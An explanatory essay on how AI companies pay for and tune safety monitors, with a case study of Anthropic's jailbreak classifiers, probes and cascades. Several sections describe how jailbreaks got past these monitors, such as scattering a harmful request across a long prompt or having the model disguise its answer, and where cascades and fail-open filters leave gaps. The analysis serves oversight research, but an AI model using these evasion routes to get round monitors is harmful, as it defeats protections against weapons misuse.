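# Shared infrastructure for cutting inference costs and monitoring safety at AI companies

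## How AI requests are served, checked and paid for

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to large language models, programs that read text and write a reply. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Every reply takes computation, so the companies try to make each one cheaper. They also run safety monitors, automated systems that check requests, outputs or model activity for harm or misuse, such as an attempt to get help with a weapon. A monitor's inference overhead is the extra computation it needs, as a percentage of the computation used to answer the request.

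Cost-saving tools and safety monitors work on the same traffic, often on the same machines, and some share parts. A monitor can read numbers the model computes anyway, pass a suspicious request to a cheaper model, or identify a customer who is copying the product. A safety monitor is dual-purpose if it also saves computation or protects revenue, or if it shares parts with a system that does. The second purpose gives a company another reason to fund and maintain the monitor, but it also gives the people who tune it a reason to tune it for savings or revenue. Companies publish few safety budgets, so outsiders have to infer most of this from designs, prices and update records.

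### The path of a request

Software first splits the text of a request into tokens, pieces of about a word or less. The model reads and writes in tokens, and customers pay by the token. In some products a router then chooses which model answers, as OpenAI's routers do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The choice matters because models differ widely in price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a page of developer documentation current in December 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs a customer 16 cents with Fable and a fifth of a cent with Haiku. Price doesn't directly measure what a request costs to run, but an eighty-fold gap in price probably reflects a large gap in computation.

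A scheduler then picks the machine that will handle the request. *Simple is Better* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Bailian, Alibaba's service for running AI models. The machine handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole input and produces the first token of the reply. It then produces the rest one token at a time, in a phase called decode. The machine keeps the intermediate results for every token it has processed, known as key-value states, so it doesn't have to recompute them. They stay in memory after the reply ends, and a later request that begins with the same text can skip that part of prefill.

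This stored computation is called the prompt cache. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a stretch of text for half an hour and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If ten requests share a long opening, processing that opening costs a total of 2.15 times the normal price, instead of ten times without the cache.

The scheduler has to weigh stored text against load, because the machine that holds the right text may also be the busiest. For each machine, Zhang and colleagues multiply the number of input tokens it would have to process afresh by the number of requests it already has, then send the new request to the machine with the lowest product. On real traffic, this cut the wait for the first token by 39% compared with the scheduler Bailian had been using. When traffic nears capacity, Bailian commonly moves requests to another cluster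 or, in non-critical cases, rejects them, so a request can be refused because of load rather than because of what the customer asked.

Reuse works only if the new request matches the stored text exactly from its first token. If a monitor responds to a suspicious conversation by inserting a warning to the model near the beginning, the company can't reuse the stored work after that point and has to process that part of the conversation again at full cost. A warning at the end leaves the cache intact, so an engineer who cares about cost will prefer the end, whether or not the warning works better there. Companies also give up some possible reuse to protect privacy. OpenAI warns that people can submit guessed prompts and watch for cache hits to learn whether someone else has sent the same text, and it lets developers keep their users' caches apart. Anthropic never shares caches between organizations.

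Safety checks can run before the model starts, while it writes, or after it finishes. Most are classifiers, which are models that assign an input to a category, such as harmful or harmless, usually with a score. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifiers used with OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They grade both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale from safe to high. If a prompt scores above the permitted level, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. When the service sends a reply piece by piece, it stops as soon as the filter finds forbidden content. Either action can save computation, but blocking a prompt avoids all the computation for the answer only if the check finishes before the model starts.

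Microsoft also documents that when the filter fails or takes too long, the customer receives the unfiltered answer with an error code. The company has put availability and speed ahead of the check. Blocking all traffic whenever the filter failed would be safer, but it would turn each failure into an outage for the whole service.

After the model replies, the company logs the request. On Azure, Microsoft runs a separate system that tracks each customer's usage over time, including how often and how severely the classifiers have flagged it, and authorized employees may then review flagged content. Companies need much the same records of who sent how much and when to bill customers and detect fraud, so safety and revenue protection could naturally share a system for account-level monitoring.

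### What a check has to read

A monitor's cost depends mostly on whether it has to process the text again. As a language model runs, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. These carry a good deal of information about the text's meaning. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the activations as input, so it doesn't need to process the text again. A text classifier is a separate model and has to process the request from the beginning.

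*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives approximate formulas for the computation that monitoring adds. For a request of n tokens, a probe that averages the main model's activations over the text needs about n × H operations, where H is the number of activations per token at the layer the probe reads. A text monitor with P parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) needs about 2 × P × n. With 1,000 tokens and 5,000 activations per token, the probe needs about 5 million operations. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 16 trillion for the same request, roughly three million times as many.

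That estimate includes no extra computation for the activations, because the main model has to produce them anyway to answer the request. The saving disappears when the probe was trained on a different model from the one that answers. *When Do Model Internals Help?* includes a test in which small models wrote the replies and a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then read the whole exchange to produce activations for the probes. Detection was good, but the larger model had to make a full extra pass over the text. A company with a router has the same problem whenever the router picks a model that has no probe. The company can then train a probe for that model, run the extra pass through a model that has one, or go without.

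In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm. Overall, the probes did about as well as medium-sized text monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. But when false positives, or harmless conversations wrongly flagged, were limited to 1% of all harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should act alone where a false positive directly affects a user, and that probes are better used as first filters, where a mistake only leads to a second check.

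Long conversations further raise the cost of text monitors. If a monitor reads each message once, its cost grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. If it rereads the whole conversation at each new message, its cost grows roughly with the square of the length, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). However, a plan spread over ten innocent-looking messages may be visible only when they are read together. A monitor that reasons in text before giving a score also produces ten to a hundred times as much output.

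Prompt caching, which was built to cut prices, can also make a more thorough safety monitor affordable. For ten messages of 2,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation at each new message processes 110,000. If the second monitor can store the earlier messages and reuse them at OpenAI's usual rates, its cost falls to that of about 34,000 uncached tokens. Its budget would then depend on cache settings that somebody else chooses for other reasons.

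### Cascades and the budget for a second look

Cheap checks make more mistakes and accurate ones are expensive, so companies combine them. In a cascade, a cheap check runs on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the idea to Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2001 face detector, which used quick tests to rule out most of an image before slower tests ran on the rest.

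The cost of a two-stage cascade is

C = c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of traffic that the cheap check passes on. In an invented example, the cheap check costs 0.1% of inference and the expensive one 20%, and the cheap check passes on 5% of requests. The total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%. Running the expensive check on everything would cost 20%. Anthropic, for its jailbreak classifiers, and Google DeepMind, for its misuse probes on Gemini, have measured such costs on systems of their own.

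*StepShield* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. Fixed text patterns, which cost practically nothing, are enough to judge 74.2% of the steps. A language model judges the rest at $0.0003 a step, so the bill falls by the same percentage. The share of steps passed to the language model rises only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the proportion of rogue behavior rises from 1% to 20%.

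That stability is reassuring for budgeting but less so for safety. When harm is rare, nearly all of f consists of harmless requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, and the cheap check passes on 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, then f is about 5.1%, and harmful requests account for less than 0.1 percentage points of it. The only practical way to halve f is therefore to raise the cheap check's threshold, the score above which it flags a request, until it passes on half as many harmless requests. With the higher threshold, the check also misses more harmful requests.

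A cascade of this kind can catch only the harmful requests that its first stage passes on, which in the example is 80% of them. A second check that recognizes nine in ten of those catches 72% overall, so a perfect second check would add only eight points. A budget for f therefore also limits detection, even if whoever sets it means only to limit spending.

If the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues ran before the 20% check in the invented example and passed on 1% of harmless traffic, the cascade would cost about 0.3% as much as inference. It could catch at most 43% of the high-stakes conversations, however good the second check was. McKenzie and colleagues report substantially better detection when they allow the probe a false-positive rate of 20 to 40%. At 30%, the cascade would cost about 6.1% as much as inference. Viola and Jones also accepted a high false-positive rate in one of their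 early filters, which almost never missed a face but wrongly passed on about half of the regions without one. This was practical because their later stages also needed little computation.

Some designs avoid the strict limit. McKenzie and colleagues use the probe's score alone for most conversations, including those it rates as clearly dangerous. They send only the uncertain ones, those nearest the middle of the ranking, to a text monitor and average the two scores. The combination beat either method alone at a given cost. However, the test sets held equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so the uncertain cases lay in the middle of the ranking. In live traffic with one harmful request in a thousand, the middle would consist almost entirely of harmless requests, and a company would have to send requests from much higher up the ranking instead. The design also doesn't help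 with a harmful request that the probe confidently scores as safe, because the text monitor never checks it.

### When it pays to flag a request

Someone has to decide how high a monitor's score must be before acting on it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. This can justify acting on an unlikely possibility, as when a bank refuses a very large card payment that is probably legitimate.

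For a company deciding whether to flag a request, let p be the probability that the request is harmful, L the company's loss from a missed harm, and F the cost of a false positive, such as an annoyed customer. Acting on a flag may add a cost c, for a human review or for a second model that has to read the conversation afresh. It may also save computation worth s, because the company sends a refusal or answers with a cheaper model. Assume for now that a flag always prevents the harm. The company then faces these costs:

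| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Flag it | c − s | F + c − s |
| Let it through | L | 0 |

Letting the request through costs p × L on average. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × F + c − s. Flagging is cheaper when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × F + c − s, which rearranges to

p > (F + c − s) / (L + F)

If a missed harm costs 99 units, a false positive costs 1, and flagging has no other costs or savings, the company should flag every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. An added cost of c = 1 per flag raises the threshold to 2%. A saving of s = 0.5 per flag, with c = 0, lowers it to 0.5%.

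A monitor that saves computation should flag more requests and therefore misses less harm, contrary to the usual worry that saving money compromises safety. But the extra flags are concentrated on requests that are expensive to answer. Suppose blocking a request that would set off hours of work by an agent saves 0.9, while blocking one that needs a two-line answer saves 0.1. The threshold for flagging is then 0.1% for the first and 0.9% for the second. Two people with equally dangerous requests would face different thresholds because one of them wanted a longer answer. Elkan discusses the same pattern in card fraud, where the loss from approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size.

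If the saving is at least as large as F + c, the threshold falls to zero or below and the cheapest policy is to flag everything, regardless of risk. This can happen even if the company refuses no requests. If it answers flagged requests with a cheaper model and most customers do not notice, F is close to zero and even a small saving is enough. The company might as well move everyone to the cheaper model on price grounds alone. Conversely, a company should never flag anything if acting on a flag costs more, net of savings, than the harm does.

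The assumption that flags prevent harm is a strong one, because a person whose request fails can rephrase it, open another account or use a different company's model. If a flag prevents only a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes (F + c − s) / (e × L + F). With the original numbers and e at one half, it rises from 1% to almost 2%. With e at zero and a saving of 0.5, flags prevent no harm, but the company would still gain by flagging requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful, because the formula counts no loss from annoying a person with bad intentions.

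L is also questionable because it counts only the company's own loss, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation, while much of the harm from misuse falls on people who are not its customers. If the company bears only a tenth of a total loss of 99, its threshold is about 9% instead of 1%. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows L precisely. F and s are much easier to estimate from complaints, cancellations and computing bills, so a manager is likely to rely on them more than on L.

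Thresholds in real products are cruder than the formula. Google's *Safety settings*, its documentation for Gemini developers, describes a few levels for each category of harm, from blocking only content that is very probably unsafe to blocking anything with even a low probability of being unsafe. The filter acts on probability alone, and Google warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe. The filter therefore estimates the formula's p, and developers have to account for L by choosing a stricter level where a mistake would be worse. These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Developers cannot turn off protections against a few core harms, such as child endangerment.

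### Two hypotheses about shared monitors

There are two hypotheses about what might happen to a safety monitor that also cuts costs or protects revenue. The funding hypothesis is that it gets better staff, more frequent updates and more protection from budget cuts than a monitor that only prevents harm. Prevented harm is hard to measure, so a safety team that asks for more engineers has trouble showing what the last ones achieved, whereas savings in computation show up every month. The displacement hypothesis is that the monitor survives, but its owners gradually tune it for savings or revenue because those are easier to measure than safety.

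The displacement hypothesis has a well-known basis in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer and a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity. A teacher who earns more for higher scores will work harder on basic skills, partly by spending less time on other things.

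The formal model has two tasks, and the employer observes only the first. The worker divides effort between them at some personal cost and receives a fixed wage plus a reward, a, for each unit of measured output. If the measurement is perfect, the best reward for the employer is

a = B1 − B2 × C12 / C22

B1 is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B2 is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C22 is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome. C12 is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, as when both compete for the same hours, and negative if it makes the other easier. Noise in the measurement brings the reward closer to zero.

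Suppose the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, so that B1 = 1 and B2 = 2, and let C22 = 1. If the tasks do not interact (C12 = 0), the best reward is 1, the full value of the measured output. If C12 is 0.5, the best reward is zero, even though the employer values the measured task and can measure it perfectly. If C12 is −0.5, the best reward is 2, more than the measured output is worth, because paying for the measured task also increases output on the unmeasured one.

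Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result, in which the best contract for a builder renovating a house is a fixed wage with no bonus. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful the builder is, and the job is worthless without care. The builder has to divide time between punctuality and care, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all of the builder's effort to punctuality. The fixed wage works because the model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and do not mind which task they spend it on.

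At an AI company, the worker corresponds to the team that runs a shared monitor, the measured task to saving computation or revenue, and the unmeasured task to preventing harm. The fit is imperfect. Prevention is hard to measure, but a company can measure some of its monitor's misses by attacking its own system or by testing the monitor on known harmful requests. Engineers may also care about safety for its own sake, which works against the drift toward the measured task.

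The two hypotheses differ in the sign of C12. Collecting activations from a running model takes a lot of engineering, but if a cost-cutting project funds that work, adding a new safety probe costs little. In that case the tasks help each other, and rewarding the savings is good for safety. The tasks conflict in a cascade, where reducing f, the share of traffic passed on, saves money but lowers the maximum possible detection rate. Both relationships can exist in one monitor, so it could be better funded than single-purpose monitors and still drift toward saving money.

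Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that, where tasks can be separated, the employer should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with weak rewards. If the tasks can't be separated, rules can partly replace rewards. Similarly, an AI company could give its safety team a separate budget, or make a rule that nobody may raise a threshold to save money.

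Four kinds of evidence would help decide between the hypotheses, and budgets would be the most direct. If the funding hypothesis is right, dual-purpose monitors should get more staff and computing power than single-purpose monitors at the same company that deal with comparable harms. A sharper test is whether that support shrinks if the saving disappears, for instance because inference becomes very cheap. Budgets alone would reveal little about displacement, since a company can spend generously on a monitor that it tunes for the wrong thing.

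Update records, such as release notes, successive papers and changes to documentation, are easier to find. Frequent updates would favor the funding hypothesis. If successive updates reduced false positives, delay and overhead but gave no new figures for missed harms, that would suggest displacement. It would not prove it, because reducing these problems also makes it easier for a company to keep the monitor running.

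Stated tuning goals are more informative. A company can set the share of harmful requests it wants to catch and look for the cheapest system that does so, or it can set a budget and accept the detection rate that results. The two systems may look identical at release, but when attackers adapt, the first company has to spend more to keep meeting its target, while the second lets detection fall.

The last sort is changes in coverage. If displacement is occurring, companies would build classifiers early for harms that also hurt them commercially, such as the copying of a model, and delay or drop those for harms that cost them nothing. They would also move thresholds when the price of computation changes, even if the requests are no more or less dangerous.

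Any of these patterns can have another cause. A new law, a public scandal or a serious attack can bring money and updates to a monitor, whatever else it does. So can its position in the serving system. If a broken monitor stops customers from getting answers, engineers will repair it within the hour, even if it has never saved the company money. By contrast, customers still get answers when Azure's content filter fails, so few will complain.

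## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Anthropic has published cost, refusal and attack figures for several versions of a safety monitor that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. In early 2025 the monitor consisted of separate language models that read every conversation alongside Claude, Anthropic's model. A year later, a small probe on Claude's activations was the only check on about 95% of traffic, and the monitor had become far cheaper. The figures show where the savings came from and, less clearly, what else Anthropic gained from them.

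### Two classifiers and a second reading

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) is about stopping people without scientific training from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person would need correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works once is of limited use. The paper therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field.

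Training a classifier takes many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and Sharma and colleagues had language models write them. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The chemistry list, for example, permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids purifying restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers then translated and reworded these, added known jailbreak techniques to them, and had a model devise further attacks. They also added harmless queries from contractors to reduce false positives. To cover a new kind of harm, a company can change the list and generate new examples, which is quicker than collecting real ones.

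They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it. After each token Claude writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. The user may already have read something harmful by then, but Sharma and colleagues found that this happened in only 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

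A prototype did well in red-teaming, in which a system's owner has people try to break it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make the prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No one found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes such a system as perhaps safer but impractical to deploy.

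The figures people usually quote are for a later version of the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues built it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave it a longer list of harmless content and reset the thresholds. Automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons succeeded 4.4% of the time against it, compared with 86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The inference overhead was 23.7%.

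In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers did slow jailbreaking, since Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours.

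Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% overhead from the models' list prices and the average length of exchanges on Claude.ai (19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output), rather than measuring it on running machines. The classifiers read both input and output, so about 97% of what they read is input that Claude has to process anyway, and nearly all of the overhead comes from reading the prompt twice.

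### Reusing Claude's work on the prompt

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to avoid the second reading, using prompts about biological weapons. The method that needed less compute was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score.

The other method was to retrain a copy of the model's last layer, or last few layers, to judge whether a prompt was harmful. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The copy takes its input from the main model's earlier layers, so only the retrained layers add computation. Claude's replies don't change because the original layers stay as they were.

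A probe must turn the activations for thousands of tokens into one decision. Averaging them over the whole prompt works badly when the prompt is long, because a dangerous passage of 100 tokens makes up only half a percent of a 19,000-token prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues got better results by scoring each token separately and keeping a running average in which the newest token counts for half. The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. One token with a score of 1 among zeros raises the average to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875, so a short dangerous passage stands out wherever it occurs. They also tried adding a question about biological harm after the prompt and reading the activations there, which takes more computation because the model has to process the question.

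The researchers compared these methods with standalone classifiers of several sizes. The costs for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret.

| Method | Approximate cost, as % of main model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1 | Worse than the smallest standalone classifier, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe with running average | 0.1 | Between standalone classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
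| Probe after an added question | 3 | Similar to the running average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | Slightly better than a standalone classifier that costs 25% |

The retrained layer performed as well as a standalone classifier with about a sixth of the compute, and retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The comparison may overstate the advantage of both methods, because the small standalone classifiers would probably have done better with more training data.

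Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also built a cascade with these probes as the first stage and a full-size classifier as the second. This cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. A full-size classifier costs about as much to run as the main model, so a probe can save that much only if it sends the classifier fewer than about 10% of harmless prompts. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, because the two stages made different mistakes and the probe cleared some harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

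The researchers acknowledged that nobody had attacked these monitors directly. The human-written attacks in the test came from people who were trying to beat other classifiers on other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. An attacker who adapts to the defense might find probes easier to beat than standalone classifiers, partly because a probe sits inside the model that the attacker is already manipulating. In a cascade, the attacker only has to get past the weaker first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wrote that adaptive testing "would be required before real world deployment".

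### From two classifiers to a probe and a cascade

By then Anthropic was using the original design or preparing to use it. It released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this type in May 2025. Further attacks exposed a weakness in having one classifier read only the prompt and the other only the reply. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long prompt in harmless-looking pieces, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

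*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then reads the reply in the context of the prompt, in batches as Claude writes it. Even with its work on the prompt cached between batches, it cost 50% more to run than the pair, because a Haiku-sized model now read the replies instead of a smaller one.

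They then turned the exchange classifier into a cascade. A model about a third the size of the main classifier read all traffic and passed on about 10% of it.

The last step was to replace the small model with a probe that reads activations from all of Claude's layers. Training it was awkward because each example had one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so penalizing every low score in them would train the probe to give high scores to ordinary openings.

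Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by concentrating the penalty on the tokens with the highest scores. The probe then gets almost no penalty for giving a harmless opening a low score, as long as the score rises once the harm appears. It gets a large penalty for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did better than the small model it would replace and almost as well as the larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

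In the finished system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange during the reply. If the score stays below a threshold, no other classifier runs. If it goes above, the system passes the exchange to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

These scores are logits, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and higher scores to higher probabilities. Suppose the probe's score is 2, or 88%, and the classifier's is −3, or 5%. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, or about 44%. The classifier, which costs more to run, lowers the estimate considerably but does not determine it alone. The probe, which Anthropic introduced to cut costs, therefore has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision. The researchers also had a safety reason for including it. The mistakes of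 the probe and the external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either the probe or the external classifier alone.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They call this a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. If there were no second stage and the system refused everything the probe escalated, it would have turned away about one request in 18.

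Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found one that worked on all eight. The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
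|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small first-stage model | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

### Where the 40-fold saving came from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the production system uses 1/40 as much compute as their baseline, the single exchange classifier, which was the most compute-intensive of the four. It uses about 1/29 as much as the separate input and output classifiers.

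Neither number is comparable with the 23.7% from 2025, which measures the monitor's computation as a share of Claude's own, while the 40-fold figure compares one monitor with another. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the production system's overhead as roughly 1% if the company applied it to Claude Opus 4 traffic. That figure isn't directly comparable with 23.7% either, because Opus 4 costs more to run than the Sonnet model in the earlier estimate, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage to the cost.

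The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the saving. A newer model and more efficient software made the main classifier three times cheaper, cutting the relative cost from 150 to 50. Adding the small first-stage model reduced it to 27.8. The small model accounted for 21.4 of that, or about 77%, because it had to read everything. Replacing it with the probe, which does the same job at almost no cost, leaves 6.4. The probe also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the cost to 3.5.

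Sharing Claude's computation thus directly cut the monitor's cost by a little over a factor of four. This was the largest single reduction, but the newer classifier contributed almost as much. A company without access to the main model's activations could still have made the monitor about five times cheaper.

Escalation may have dropped from 10% to 5.5% because the probe was more accurate, which would have no downside, or because the threshold was higher, which would let more attacks through unexamined. For the earlier cascade, the researchers set the first-stage threshold so that the small model escalated the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and they accepted the resulting escalation rate. They don't describe such a rule for the probe.

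### Robustness at a lower price

The cheapest system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities found, but the counts are small. Red-teamers found one in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about 1.8 at the exchange classifier's rate and about 3.7 at the rate for the original pair of classifiers. The difference between one and 1.8 could easily be luck.

The evidence for the exchange classifier is better. The three systems that use one had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate. The questions and rewards changed between campaigns, so this isn't a controlled experiment either. Still, it is most likely that robustness improved when Anthropic made the monitor more expensive to run, and that later cost cuts preserved the improvement without clearly adding to it.

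Some attackers are also stronger than the bounty hunters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later found that jailbreaks could evade the deployed biology classifiers on three Claude models at least 92% of the time, with little loss of model capability. The red-teaming record is therefore better evidence of how the four systems compare than of how safe any of them is. The later result also doesn't settle whether the savings reduced safety, since a more expensive monitor might have failed in the same way.

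### Did cheaper monitoring lead to wider monitoring?

Anthropic's classifiers are a weak test of the funding hypothesis. They are dual-purpose because the probe shares computation with the model that serves customers. But they have never saved money compared with having no classifiers, so a company that cared only about its computing costs would have switched them off.

Anthropic had another reason to pay for the classifiers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4 and added the classifiers as a precaution. It described their overhead as moderate. Anthropic made the commitment before it had a cheaper version, so low cost can't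 be why it funded the classifiers. The lower cost may have helped to keep them in place, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that the cost and refusals of the 2025 system limited its viability.

If savings pay for wider coverage, the classifiers should have spread to more subjects and models as they became cheaper. In May 2025 they covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was considering extending them to other weapons. The 2026 research versions also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the production classifier that outsiders tested that year was still a biology classifier. Coverage of models grew from Opus 4 to include Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Lower cost probably made this easier, especially for Sonnet, which is cheaper to run, so the same classifier adds a larger percentage to its cost. But the scaling policy would have required protection for more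 capable models whatever the cost.

An organization can fail to connect a monitor to part of its traffic even when the monitor requires little computation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for those chats for 11 months. The computational overhead is about 1%, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

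The best evidence that shared computation widens coverage comes from a different Anthropic monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it replies. Because the processed conversation is still in the cache, Claude only has to read a short instruction and write a brief verdict. The verdict covers any potentially harmful request, including ordinary violations of Anthropic's usage policy. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

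Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which itself misses some cases. But since June 2026 the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Reusing stored computation seems to have allowed monitoring that Anthropic would otherwise have had to limit to a sample or do without.

Self-assessment also removes the need to train a new probe for each new model, which is work that inference overhead doesn't include. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied how much labeled data this training takes, using 20 open models and up to a million examples. It measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one, which is 50% for guessing. When probes had to tell true statements from false ones, the lowest error they could reach fell from 18% for a model with half a billion parameters to 5.6%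 for one with 72 billion. To get halfway from guessing to its best performance, the probe needed 8,200 labeled examples on the smaller model and 240 on the larger.

These trends favor companies with large models, because probes become more accurate and need fewer examples as models grow. Companies still have to collect examples for every new harm and check the probe after every release. A team that reports only inference overhead could make a monitor look almost free even if it takes several engineers to maintain. Anthropic has published no staffing or budget figures for its probes.

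### Refusal limits and the choice of thresholds

Displacement would show up in how Anthropic sets its thresholds. For the 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. The classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limit was 5% for single questions from WildChat and for a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. For the 2026 comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

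In both cases the researchers first fixed the number of refusals and accepted whatever detection rate resulted. Under Elkan's rule, they would lower the threshold if a new model could give a weapon-maker ten times as much help, which would cause more refusals, but a fixed limit on refusals stays the same until somebody changes it.

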